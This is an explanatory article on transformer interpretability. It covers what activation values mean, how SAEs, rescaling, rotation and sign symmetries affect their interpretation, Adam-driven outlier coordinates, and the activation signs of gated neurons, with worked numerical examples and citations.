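# How to read the sign, size and basis of activations in transformer models

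## What an activation value is

A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes for each position how likely every token in its vocabulary is to come next. The intermediate numbers in this computation are called activations. Unlike the model's weights, which are fixed after training, activations depend on the input text. An activation value is one of these numbers, computed at one point in the network for one token.

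Researchers commonly interpret activation values in three ways, each of which is correct only in some cases. The first treats the sign as showing whether the value counts for or against something. The second treats size as importance, so that a value of 8 matters more to the output than a value of 2. The third treats size as confidence, so that 8 indicates higher confidence than 2 that something is present. Whether an interpretation is correct in a given case depends on information beyond the value itself, mostly about how later parts of the model use it.

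### One token's path through the network

The model first looks up a vector for the token, called its embedding. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, this is a list of 768 numbers. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector that the model carries from layer to layer for each token. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network), and each block adds its output to the stream. After any number of layers, the stream therefore equals the embedding plus the sum of all the block outputs so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

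In modern models, a normalisation layer rescales the stream vector at the input to each block. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and many later models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Because of the division, each entry's normalised value depends on the size of all the others.

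Attention moves information between positions. For each token, an attention head computes weights over that token's position and the earlier ones. It transforms the vectors at those positions with learned matrices and adds their weighted sum to the token's residual stream.

The MLP works on each position separately. In its classic form it computes

MLP(x) = W₂ g(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where x is the normalised stream. Each row of W₁ holds the reading weights of one neuron. Multiplying them with the entries of x and adding a bias gives the neuron's pre-activation. The function g, the nonlinearity, then acts on each neuron's number separately. ReLU, the simplest choice, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone; GELU is a smooth version of it. Finally, each column of W₂ holds the output weights of one neuron. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, so roughly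 36,000 neurons take a value on every token it reads.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the normalised stream is that token's logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the probabilities as softmax(U · LN(h)), where h is the final stream, LN is the normalisation and U is the unembedding. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change them.

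### Four numbers under one name

The word "activation" can refer to several quantities along this path. Ferrando and colleagues use it for any intermediate representation, but reserve "neuron" for a value after the nonlinearity. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports "activations" measured before the nonlinearity. The table separates the four quantities that people most often mean. The quantity in the last row comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the transformer's activations.

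| Number | Formula | Possible signs | Vector that it multiplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream coordinate | entry j of the stream h | either | the axis of coordinate j |
| Neuron's pre-activation | reading weights · x + bias | either | none: it goes into the nonlinearity |
| Neuron's post-activation | g(pre-activation) | zero or positive with ReLU; slightly negative at times with GELU; either in gated neurons, which multiply g's result by a second weighted sum | the neuron's output weights |
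| SAE feature's value | ReLU(encoder weights · (x − b) + encoder bias) | zero or positive | the feature's decoder direction |

A neuron's pre-activation can be far from zero while its output is almost zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, which studies transformers with most of their weights at zero, reports a neuron whose pre-activation averaged −2.0 on a corpus of simple stories. The highest values, between 3.5 and 3.9, fell on verbs of speech such as "said" and "whispered". The lowest, between −7.2 and −6.4, fell mostly on "is" and "are". The neuron then applies GELU, which never returns anything below about −0.17. It leaves 3.5 almost unchanged, turns −2.0 into about −0.05, and turns −7 into something indistinguishable from zero. The neuron therefore contributes practically nothing to the residual stream at the lowest pre-activations, although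 a reader who saw only the pre-activations might conclude that it reacts to "is" about twice as strongly as to "said", and in the opposite direction.

SAEs need a little more explanation. Many neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things; Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one that reacts to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An SAE rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned stock, in the hope that each direction will stand for one thing. It has two steps. The encoder computes the features' values,

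f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

E is the encoder matrix, b and c are biases, and d₁, d₂ and so on are the decoder directions. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero on any one token. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and focused mostly on an SAE with 4,096 features. Later designs change the rule for setting values to zero. According to the survey by Barez and colleagues, JumpReLU keeps only values above a learned threshold, and top-k keeps only the k largest.

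For example, a feature might have encoder weights (0.6, 0.8), an encoder bias of −1 and b = 0. For x = (3, 1), the feature's value is 1.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 1.6. For x = (−3, 1), the encoder's output before the ReLU is −2, so the feature's value is zero. If the decoder direction is also (0.6, 0.8), the feature contributes (0.96, 1.28) to the reconstruction of (3, 1), and other features have to supply the rest. The transformer itself never computes the 1.6, which is part of a description of x that leaves some error.

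### Activation times output vector

Written neuron by neuron, the output of an MLP is a sum:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + b₂

Here m is a neuron's post-activation value and v is its output weight vector. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the equation in this form, with a bias b₂ that is the same for every token and belongs to no neuron. An activation value is thus a coefficient. Later layers don't receive m alone, but m times v, added into the residual stream with everything else. The same is true of an SAE feature, with f in place of m and the decoder direction in place of v.

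Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, show how this affects a single vocabulary token. Ignoring normalisation, a token with unembedding row u has the logit u · x. When a neuron adds mv to the stream, the logit becomes u · x + m(u · v), so the sign of m(u · v) determines whether it rises or falls. Geva and colleagues call u · v the static score and m the "dynamic coefficient". The static score depends only on the weights, while m varies with the text but is the same for every vocabulary token.

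Suppose a model's residual stream has only two coordinates, and a neuron has activation 2 and output weights (0.5, −1). The neuron adds 2 × (0.5, −1) = (1, −2) to the residual stream. If the unembedding row for "yes" is (1, 0) and the row for "no" is (0, 1), this raises the logit of "yes" by 1 and lowers the logit of "no" by 2. If these were the only two tokens and their logits started equal, the probability of "yes" would rise from 50% to about 95%. The same positive activation promotes one token and suppresses another, so calling it "for" or "against" only makes sense relative to a particular token.

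*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), a study of neurons that recur across separately trained copies of GPT-2, describes three types of neuron. Partition neurons raise the probability of one group of tokens while lowering that of another. Prediction neurons raise the probability of a coherent set of tokens and leave most others roughly unchanged, and suppression neurons lower the probability of such a set. One can identify these types from the weights alone, without running the model, by multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix and looking at the distribution of the resulting scores. The distribution has a long positive tail for a prediction neuron and a long negative tail for a suppression neuron.

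A positive product increases the token's logit. Geva and colleagues write that it increases the token's probability, but the probability also depends on how the other tokens' logits change. If the row for "no" were (0, −1), the same neuron would raise the logit of "no" by 2 and that of "yes" by 1. Starting from equal logits, the probability of "yes" would then fall from 50% to about 27%.

Some evidence suggests that the arithmetic also describes real models, where the stream has hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Geva and colleagues took a sample of output vectors and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each one. In GPT-2 the students could tie 37% of those tokens to a concept, against 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, the shares were 55.1% and 22.7%. These results are well above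 chance, but many tokens matched no concept the students could identify. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) starts from the premise that most output vectors blend several concepts, and splits each vector into directions that each concentrate on a few tokens.

Geva and colleagues also examined cases where an MLP in a 24-layer GPT-2 moved the model's eventual prediction into first place. In each case they took the ten neurons with the largest contributions, measured as the size of the activation times the length of the output vector. The scores these neurons gave the winning token averaged 1.3 and ranged from −4.9 to 8.5. So even in the layer where a token takes first place, some of the neurons with the largest contributions lower its score. Since GELU hardly goes below zero, the strongly negative scores almost certainly come from positive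 activations multiplied by output weights that point away from the token.

The neuron's effect on the output also depends on normalisation and later layers. If the final stream has a root mean square of 4, RMSNorm divides the example neuron's (1, −2) by about 4, and the logits move by 0.25 and −0.5. Every layer after the neuron also reads what it wrote. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that a feature can change which positions later attention heads attend to without aligning with any recognisable token. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found almost no features in the first layers whose decoder directions pointed to a coherent cluster of output tokens, while more than half did in the last layer. The yes/no example therefore describes a neuron near the end of a model much better than one near the start.

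### Removing an activation and adding to it

To find out what an activation does, researchers change it while the model runs. Ablation means setting an activation to zero, or to its average over many texts, and measuring how the output changes. Steering means adding a chosen multiple of a direction to the residual stream.

In the running example, ablating the neuron to zero removes (1, −2) from the stream, so "yes" loses 1 and "no" gains 2. If the neuron's average activation is 0.5, ablating it to the average removes only 1.5 × (0.5, −1), so "yes" loses 0.75 and "no" gains 1.5. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the average for its main results and notes that zero, though simpler, may put the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Steering with three times (0.5, −1) would raise "yes" by 1.5 and lower "no" by 3, whatever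 the neuron's activation.

Liu and Deng used ablation to test whether a feature's decoder direction predicts its effect. They zeroed features whose decoder directions pointed to a coherent cluster of tokens. For comparison, they paired each one with a feature that was active at the same position and had a matched norm but no such cluster, and zeroed that instead. Across layers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing the features with clusters changed the relevant logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, while removing the features without them changed it by 0.02 to 0.13. Because the paired features were roughly equal in size, the difference came from their directions.

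There is also good evidence that an activation's size is meaningful, at least in simple models. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature that responds to Arabic script. When they set it to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters and, in one passage, better at predicting a full stop. These effects were larger where the feature had been more active. Higher values were also a more reliable sign of Arabic text, which made up 25% of the tokens on which the feature was barely active and 98% of those on which its value exceeded 5. But their transformer had only one layer, so a feature's effect on the logits was proportional to its value, apart from rescaling by normalisation. For deeper models, they support the claim that larger activations have larger effects with "conjectures and heuristic arguments", and acknowledge that it is certain only for sufficiently small activations.

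## Choosing the coordinates in which to read activations

Two transformers can give the same probabilities for every text and still have different activation values. A reader can test an interpretation of an activation by checking whether the weights can be rewritten to change its value without changing the model's output on any input. If they can, the value has meaning only in relation to the weights around it, and anyone who ignores those weights can draw opposite conclusions about two models that behave identically.

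### Three rewritings of one model

The example neuron has activation 2 and output weights (0.5, −1), so it adds (1, −2) to the residual stream. Suppose it is a ReLU neuron and we multiply its reading weights and bias by 10. Its pre-activation and activation both go from 2 to 20. If we also divide its output weights by 10, they become (0.05, −0.1), and the neuron still adds 20 × (0.05, −0.1) = (1, −2). On texts where the pre-activation is negative, both versions give zero. The rescaling therefore makes the activation ten times larger without changing the model's output.

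The rescaling works because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for every positive number c. GELU doesn't have this property, since it turns 0.5 into about 0.35 and 5 into almost exactly 5, so a tenfold input gives more than a fourteenfold output. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), which examines how training algorithms respond to such rewritings, therefore lists the rescaling as exact for ReLU and excludes it for GELU. The factor c also can't be negative, because flipping the sign of a ReLU neuron's reading weights would turn a pre-activation of 2 into −2, and the neuron would output zero.

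Gated neurons do allow a sign flip. In SwiGLU, which Llama models use, the gate goes through a smooth nonlinearity called SiLU and then multiplies a plain weighted sum of the inputs. Say the gate gives 0.5 and the weighted sum is 4, so the activation is 2. If we flip the signs of the weights in the sum, it becomes −4 and the activation becomes −2. If we also flip the output weights from (0.5, −1) to (−0.5, 1), the neuron still adds −2 × (−0.5, 1) = (1, −2).

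*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) derives the general rule that multiplying a neuron's linear input by a constant and dividing its output weights by the same constant preserves the neuron's contribution on every input. According to *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), the constants can form any invertible diagonal matrix, so each neuron can have its own positive or negative constant. The gate cannot be rescaled this way, because SiLU turns 1 into 0.73 but −1 into −0.27. The architecture therefore fixes the gate's sign, but the sign of the whole activation depends on which of these equivalent versions training happened to produce.

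The last rewriting changes the residual stream itself. Rotating a two-coordinate vector by 90 degrees turns (a, b) into (−b, a), so (1, −2) becomes (2, 1). To keep the model's behaviour the same, we must also rotate everything that reads from the stream or writes to it. The neuron's output weights become (1, 0.5), the unembedding row for "yes" becomes (0, 1) and the row for "no" becomes (−1, 0). The neuron now raises the logit of "yes" by (0, 1) · (2, 1) = 1 and changes the logit of "no" by (−1, 0) · (2, 1) = −2, as before. Its activation is still 2, because we rotated its reading weights too. But the second coordinate of the stream has changed from −2 to 1, so its negative sign was not by itself evidence against anything.

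### Where rotation fails

Rotating the neurons of an MLP changes what the model computes, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two ReLU neurons have pre-activations (2, −1), ReLU gives (2, 0), which a 90-degree rotation turns into (0, 2). Rotating first gives (1, 2), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the order matters, no change to the neighbouring weights can undo the rotation for all inputs. A basis that an architecture singles out in this way is called a privileged basis.

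Normalisation of the residual stream can depend on the basis. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square, which a rotation doesn't change, but it also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. If the gains are 1 and 3, a 45-degree rotation mixes a coordinate that should be tripled with one that should stay the same. We can avoid this by folding the gains into the weights applied to the normalised vector and then setting the gains to 1. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which depends on the basis too. The subtraction turns (1, −2) into (1.5, −1.5), but if we first rotate (1, −2) by 90 degrees to (2, 1), the result is the much shorter (0.5, −0.5). Subtracting the mean is linear, so we can move it into the weights that write to the stream, after which LayerNorm works like RMSNorm.

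Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, considers which changes of coordinates are still possible without folding. With RMSNorm, one can reorder the coordinates and flip the sign of each one independently. LayerNorm also allows reordering, but all the signs must be flipped together. In the example, flipping the sign of the second coordinate turns (1, −2) into (1, 2) and the row for "no" into (0, −1), and the logit of "no" still falls by 2. A model with RMSNorm and 4,096 coordinates therefore has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ versions that differ only in their signs.

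Sweeney checked this on seven models, among them Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Random rewritings of the permitted kind changed the logits by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Independent sign flips in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed them by about 106. Sweeney also moved a small set of weight updates, which had taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to classify the sentiment of film reviews, to a rewritten copy of the model. Accuracy was 94.4% with the signs converted, against 94.5% originally. It fell to 52.3%, no better than without the updates, when the coordinates were correctly reordered but the signs were ignored.

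| Number | Multiplying by a positive constant | Flipping the sign | Rotating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU neuron's activation | yes | no | no |
| GELU neuron's activation | no | no | no |
| SwiGLU neuron's activation | yes | yes | no |
| Stream coordinate, RMSNorm | only all coordinates together | yes, each on its own | yes, after folding in the gains |
| Stream coordinate, LayerNorm | only all coordinates together | only all coordinates together | yes, after folding in the gains and the mean |
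| SAE feature's value, with ReLU | yes | no | no |

"Yes" means that the neighbouring weights can compensate for the change and keep the output the same. For the SAE, the output is the reconstruction. Researchers usually remove the SAE's freedom of scale by requiring every decoder direction to have length 1.

A "no" in the table is weaker evidence than a "yes". The activation of a GELU neuron passes the test, but its effect on the token "yes" or "no" still depends on the output weights. The quantities that stay the same under all these rewritings are combinations, such as the dot product of what a neuron adds to the residual stream with an unembedding row. For the example neuron and the token "yes", that product is 1 in every version of the model.

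### The choice of zero

The sign of a number also depends on where one puts zero. Suppose the example neuron's activation averages 0.5 over many texts and is 0.2 on the current token. It adds 0.2 × (0.5, −1) = (0.1, −0.2) to the stream, which raises "yes" and lowers "no". But we can also describe the MLP's output by counting from the average. The average contribution, 0.5 × (0.5, −1) = (0.25, −0.5), then joins the MLP's bias, and the neuron's own coefficient becomes 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The sum is the same:

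(0.25, −0.5) − 0.3 × (0.5, −1) = (0.1, −0.2)

This token's activation pushes the model towards "yes" when compared with removing the neuron (zero ablation), but towards "no" when compared with the neuron's average activation on ordinary text (mean ablation). Anyone who reports the sign of an activation should therefore say which comparison they used.

The problem is worse for coordinates whose values lie far from zero on nearly every text. If a coordinate averages 5 and ranges from 3 to 7, its sign is always positive and gives no information about the current token, though how far it is above or below 5 may still be informative. Moving the origin of the residual stream can change which tokens a reader counts as positive, but it does not generally give an exactly equivalent model, since RMSNorm measures size from zero.

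### Are stream coordinates special in practice?

The rotation argument shows that the architecture gives no reason to expect single coordinates of the residual stream to have meaning, but training might still give them some. Researchers first suspected this because Tim Dettmers had found that large transformers have a few outlier coordinates, with values up to 20 times larger than any other. If the basis were arbitrary, a large vector should usually spread over all the coordinates. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a vector of length 20 would contribute only about 20/√1280 ≈ 0.56 to each.

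Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated this in a 200-million-parameter model at Anthropic. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that at some point exceeded 6 in absolute value. To avoid relying on a threshold, they used kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are:

kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ / (variance)²

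Elhage and colleagues argue that if a model represents concepts along random directions, the coordinates of a stream vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, so their kurtosis should be about 3. A single outlier can raise the kurtosis far above 3. If 1,279 coordinates are drawn from a standard normal distribution and one more coordinate is 20, the kurtosis is about 74.

The model's activations had kurtosis far above 3 in their original coordinates. After a random rotation of the same vectors, kurtosis was almost exactly 3, so the heavy tails were specific to the model's original coordinates rather than present in every basis. But kurtosis can miss a privileged basis, because meaningful coordinates might also have normally distributed values.

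To find the cause, Elhage and colleagues first replaced LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm with one gain for all coordinates. The tails became, if anything, heavier. Next they suspected rounding errors, since computers store activations with limited precision. They rotated every matrix of a trained model, and its loss barely changed.

In their most informative experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained two models with rotations built in. In one model, every layer applied the same fixed rotation when it read from the stream and reversed it when it wrote. In the other, each read and each write had a different rotation. Both models learned as well as an ordinary one, and in both the kurtosis of the stream was close to 3. However, the heavy tails reappeared in the model with the shared rotation, in the coordinates that the layers used for their own computations, while the model with independent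 rotations had only slight tails. The outliers therefore seem to require many layers that work in the same basis, although the model doesn't need such a basis to perform well. By elimination, Elhage and colleagues suspected that the cause was Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the weights during training, but they did not claim to have proved it.

### Why Adam is the likely cause

Adam depends on the basis because it treats each weight separately. For every weight, it keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, this makes every weight with a nonzero gradient move by the same amount. If the gradient is (3, 4), Adam moves along (1, 1), while plain gradient descent moves along (3, 4). If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves along (1, 0), which is (0.6,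 0.8) in the old coordinates. Rotating the axes therefore changes the step Adam takes, but not the step plain gradient descent takes.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) shows that reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs does not change what Adam learns, but other rotations generally do. In its matrix-fitting experiments, a general rotation changed the result by about a third of the matrix's size with Adam, and by less than one part in 10¹⁵ with gradient descent. The 90-degree rotation in the running example only swaps the two coordinates and flips one sign, so it does not affect what Adam learns, although a 45-degree rotation would.

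There is now more direct evidence that Adam causes the outliers. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before computing their running averages. This sharply reduced the kurtosis of the hidden states and practically eliminated the outliers. *S2D* (2026), which proposes a way to make activations easier to store at low precision, reviews experiments in which excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 under Adam but stayed much lower under stochastic gradient descent. Other work it reviews found fewer outliers when Adam adapted less strongly to individual weights. The explanation is now well supported, but there is still no full account of how Adam's separate treatment of each weight produces a few huge coordinates.

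None of this shows that a coordinate stands for a concept. An optimiser can make a coordinate unusually large for reasons unrelated to what the text is about, as happens with massive activations.

### Coordinates in separately trained models

If training gave the coordinates a meaning, another model of the same design might have coordinates with the same meanings, perhaps in a different order. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model with a 512-coordinate stream, each trained from different random starting weights. McCann ran the same text through pairs of copies and computed the rotation that best matched one copy's activations to the other's.

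The rotations between copies looked random. Their distance from the identity, by a standard measure, averaged 31.99, and the expected value for a random rotation in 512 dimensions is 32. If the copies had differed only in the order of their coordinates, some reordering would have reduced the distance to zero. The best reordering reduced it to 29.6, about what chance would produce. The basis also rotated during a single training run. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000, one copy's third layer rotated about half as far, by the same measure, as the copies differed from each other.

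McCann also trained an SAE on one copy and applied it to the others. From about the third layer on, it reconstructed their activations worse than a constant would. After the rotation, the SAE explained between 85% and 99% of the variance. Variance explained is a lenient measure of whether the copies share the same features, because in a toy model from the same paper, random noise with the right mean and covariance scored between 94% and 98%. A stricter test is whether individual features are active on the same tokens. The rotation raised the average correlation on this test from under 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, so a single rotation accounts for some of the difference between copies but leaves a lot unexplained.

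One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the rest. In most layers, nearly all decoder directions in one copy's SAE closely matched directions in another's without being rotated to align them, although a random rotation of the stream should have rotated the decoder directions too. McCann concludes that the decoders agree and only the encoders differ, but a decoder can't rebuild rotated activations from unrotated directions. The decoders may have matched because the SAEs started from the same initial values and kept some of them, which is worth checking.

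The results from random rotations can be consistent with the privileged basis that Elhage and colleagues found. Only 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates are outliers, and concepts may lie in arbitrary directions among the more than 1,200 others. The two studies also used different models.

Sweeney found a similar pattern at a somewhat larger scale by comparing published models. Models fine-tuned from the same base kept between 96% and 100% of their coordinates in place. But for Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, which come from separate training runs, no reordering with sign flips could predict one model's coordinates from the other's on new text, and only about 1% to 3% of coordinates had stable partners. A claim about coordinate 1,893 may therefore carry over from a base model to its chat version, but probably not to the next generation.

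### Do coordinate signs carry content?

Nalagatla defends the opposite view in *Bag of Dims*, a 2026 preprint from Amazon Web Services. In this view, the sign of each residual stream coordinate encodes content and its magnitude encodes confidence. The paper treats a concept as a set of coordinates with a typical pattern of signs, so one can detect it by counting matching signs, without training an SAE.

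The first experiment replaced each coordinate of the final stream vector with 1 or −1, according to its sign, and multiplied the result by the unembedding. The original vector scores almost 100%, so the percentages measure how often the model's prediction stays the same, not how often it is correct. Nalagatla used 200 prompts for each model.

| Model | Top prediction, signs only | Top five, signs only | Top prediction, signs of the 800 largest coordinates |
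|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 56.5% | 84.0% | 68.5% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 49.0% | 72.0% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.5% | 93.0% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.5% | 59.5% | 51.5% |

Shuffling the signs among the coordinates reduced all scores to zero. The signs clearly retain a lot of information, but they would in almost any basis. If a vector's coordinates are roughly normally distributed around zero, the vector of their signs has a cosine similarity of about √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 with the original, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A vector that points in nearly the same direction will often give the same top prediction. *Bag of Dims* does not report a control that rotates the stream and the unembedding at random and takes the signs in the new basis. Accuracy would have to fall in that control to show that the standard coordinates are special.

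To find concepts, Nalagatla chose 175 categories, such as animals or emotions, with 50 example tokens each. For each coordinate, the method compares how often the sign is positive among the category's examples and across the whole vocabulary. If it is positive for 80% of animal tokens and 20% of all tokens, the coordinate scores (1 + 0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.8. The category's pattern consists of the coordinates that score at least 0.75, each with the sign most common among the examples. Counting how many of a token's signs match the pattern separated members from other tokens with an average score of at least 0.975 in each language model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In running text the scores were lower, between 0.72 and 0.86 for the three models with reported results. Models with random weights did much worse, so the patterns come from training.

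But this method learns from examples which sign goes with which category. If someone flipped a coordinate throughout the model, it would learn the opposite sign and work as well as before, so the sign has no meaning apart from the examples. A pattern of signs over hundreds of coordinates is also geometrically much like a direction in the residual stream. Nalagatla trained a linear classifier for comparison, and its weights had the same signs as the patterns on 99.9% of the relevant coordinates. *Bag of Dims* presents this as evidence that classifiers read along the axes, but it is at least as accurate to describe counting signs as a coarse way of reading along the classifier's direction.

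Nalagatla also searched for concepts without labelled examples. Coordinates with a strongly positive or negative mean would have dominated a comparison of tokens by raw sign, so the search used signs relative to each coordinate's mean over the vocabulary. The raw and recentred signs agreed 95% of the time for coordinates with a balanced mix of signs, but often differed for strongly biased ones. The content that Nalagatla attributes to the sign therefore depends partly on the choice of origin.

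The best evidence for the account comes from an intervention in which Nalagatla flipped the signs in a category's pattern away from their typical values while the model ran, keeping the magnitudes. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and category, the logits of the category's tokens fell by about 5 to 24. Flipping the same number of random coordinates usually had a much smaller effect, although it lowered the logits by up to 4.3. The effect appeared only near the end of the network and only after a few hundred flips, so the output depends on the patterns but hardly on any single coordinate.

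*Bag of Dims* interprets the small effect of forcing coordinates towards their typical signs as showing that sign matters and magnitude doesn't. But most coordinates already had those signs, so the intervention changed very little. This kind of intervention also can't separate sign from magnitude, because flipping a coordinate from 10 to −10 moves the stream by 20, while flipping one from 0.1 to −0.1 moves it by only 0.2.

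*Bag of Dims* doesn't test whether magnitude is a calibrated measure of confidence. Such a test would group predictions by magnitude and check how often each group is correct. The closest evidence is that the largest 800 coordinates preserve predictions better than all of them together, and that coordinates whose signs change with context tend to be small. Both findings suggest the weaker claim that larger coordinates carry information more reliably. A later paper, *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026), mostly describes magnitude as "strength", though one heading keeps "confidence". It also finds that the coordinates best suited to detecting a concept are almost entirely different from those best suited to producing it. A coordinate can therefore help detect that a text is about animals but do little to make the model write about them.

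### Circuits in the neuron basis

There is a better case for treating neurons as natural units, because the nonlinearity prevents rotation. Arora and colleagues tested whether this makes a practical difference by searching Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, small sets of units that account for a particular behaviour. The model had to continue phrases such as "The athlete that the managers" with a verb that agrees in number, "like" rather than "likes". They ranked the units by attribution, a gradient-based estimate of each unit's effect, kept the top ones and set the others to their averages. A good circuit preserves the difference between the logits of the two verbs.

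The experiment compared circuits made of MLP neuron activations with circuits made of the same MLPs' output coordinates, which lie in the basis of the residual stream. The neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller, even though each MLP has 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 output coordinates. Arora and colleagues suggest that the neurons' privileged basis is responsible. With a better attribution method, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve the behaviour almost entirely, and SAE features no longer had an advantage over neurons.

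They also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They picked 23 neurons whose descriptions made sense from 257 with high attribution, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying the activations in a group by a constant changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For most of the 50 questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of its capital. Arora and colleagues label this neuron with a minus sign because it is active in the negative direction. Llama's neurons are gated, so there is an equivalent model in which the same neuron would have a plus sign.

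These results come from short, simple prompts, and a person may not be able to understand a circuit of 200 neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are still too large to interpret easily. But the results undermine the common assumption that neurons are too tangled to be useful and that one has to train an SAE first.

### Which units to read

The choice of coordinates depends on the question. Neurons are a sensible starting point for studying how a model computes its output, because they are part of the model, their basis is fixed, and what they add to the residual stream can be calculated exactly.

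SAE features are worth the extra training when a concept is spread over many neurons, or when you want to read the residual stream, which has no neurons. However, SAEs reconstruct activations with some error, and their features can't be assumed to work on a separately trained model.

Single stream coordinates are useful mainly for questions about the coordinates themselves, such as which ones contain outliers or how to store them at low precision. For other questions, it is better to take the dot product of the stream with a direction whose role is known, such as the difference between the unembedding rows of "yes" and "no". In the running example, this direction is (1, −1) and the neuron adds (1, −2) to the stream. Their dot product is 3, which is how much the neuron raises the "yes" logit relative to the "no" logit. After the 90-degree rotation, the direction is (1, 1), the neuron adds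 (2, 1), and the dot product is still 3.

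## Reading the sign of a neuron's activation

Most current open models use gated neurons, in which two opposite inputs can give activations of the same sign. The sign of a gated neuron's activation therefore often doesn't show whether the neuron's pattern is present in the text. People often assume that a positive value means the pattern is present and a negative value means it is absent, which is roughly right for neurons with a plain nonlinearity.

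### ReLU, GELU and SiLU

A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, and an activation of zero means only that the pre-activation was zero or negative. Pre-activations of −0.1 and −10 both give zero.

GELU and SiLU (also called Swish) multiply the pre-activation z by a factor between 0 and 1:

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

SiLU(z) = z · σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

GELU multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and SiLU multiplies z by the sigmoid of z. Both factors approach 1 for large positive z and 0 for large negative z, so far from zero the functions behave much like ReLU. When z is just below zero, they return small negative numbers. GELU reaches its minimum of about −0.17 at z = −0.75, and SiLU reaches its minimum of about −0.28 at z = −1.28.

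As the pre-activation falls below these points, both functions rise back towards zero. SiLU maps both −0.5 and −2.5 to about −0.19. A more negative pre-activation can therefore give a less negative activation, and a small negative activation alone isn't enough to recover the pre-activation.

An ungated GELU neuron, like those in GPT-2, can have an activation of 5 but never −5, so a large activation always means a large positive pre-activation. A negative activation means that the neuron is nearly off and subtracts at most 0.17 times its output weights.

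### The four cases of a gated neuron

Gated MLPs are now widespread in open language models and consistently outperform ungated ones, according to Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, who attribute the advantage mainly to faster training. If g is a SwiGLU neuron's gate and u its plain weighted sum, called the input from here on, the activation is SiLU(g) · u. GeGLU uses GELU in place of SiLU. Writing out SiLU gives

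activation = σ(g) · g · u

Since σ(g) is always positive, the activation has the same sign as the product of gate and input. There are four cases:

| Gate | Input | SiLU(gate) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 |

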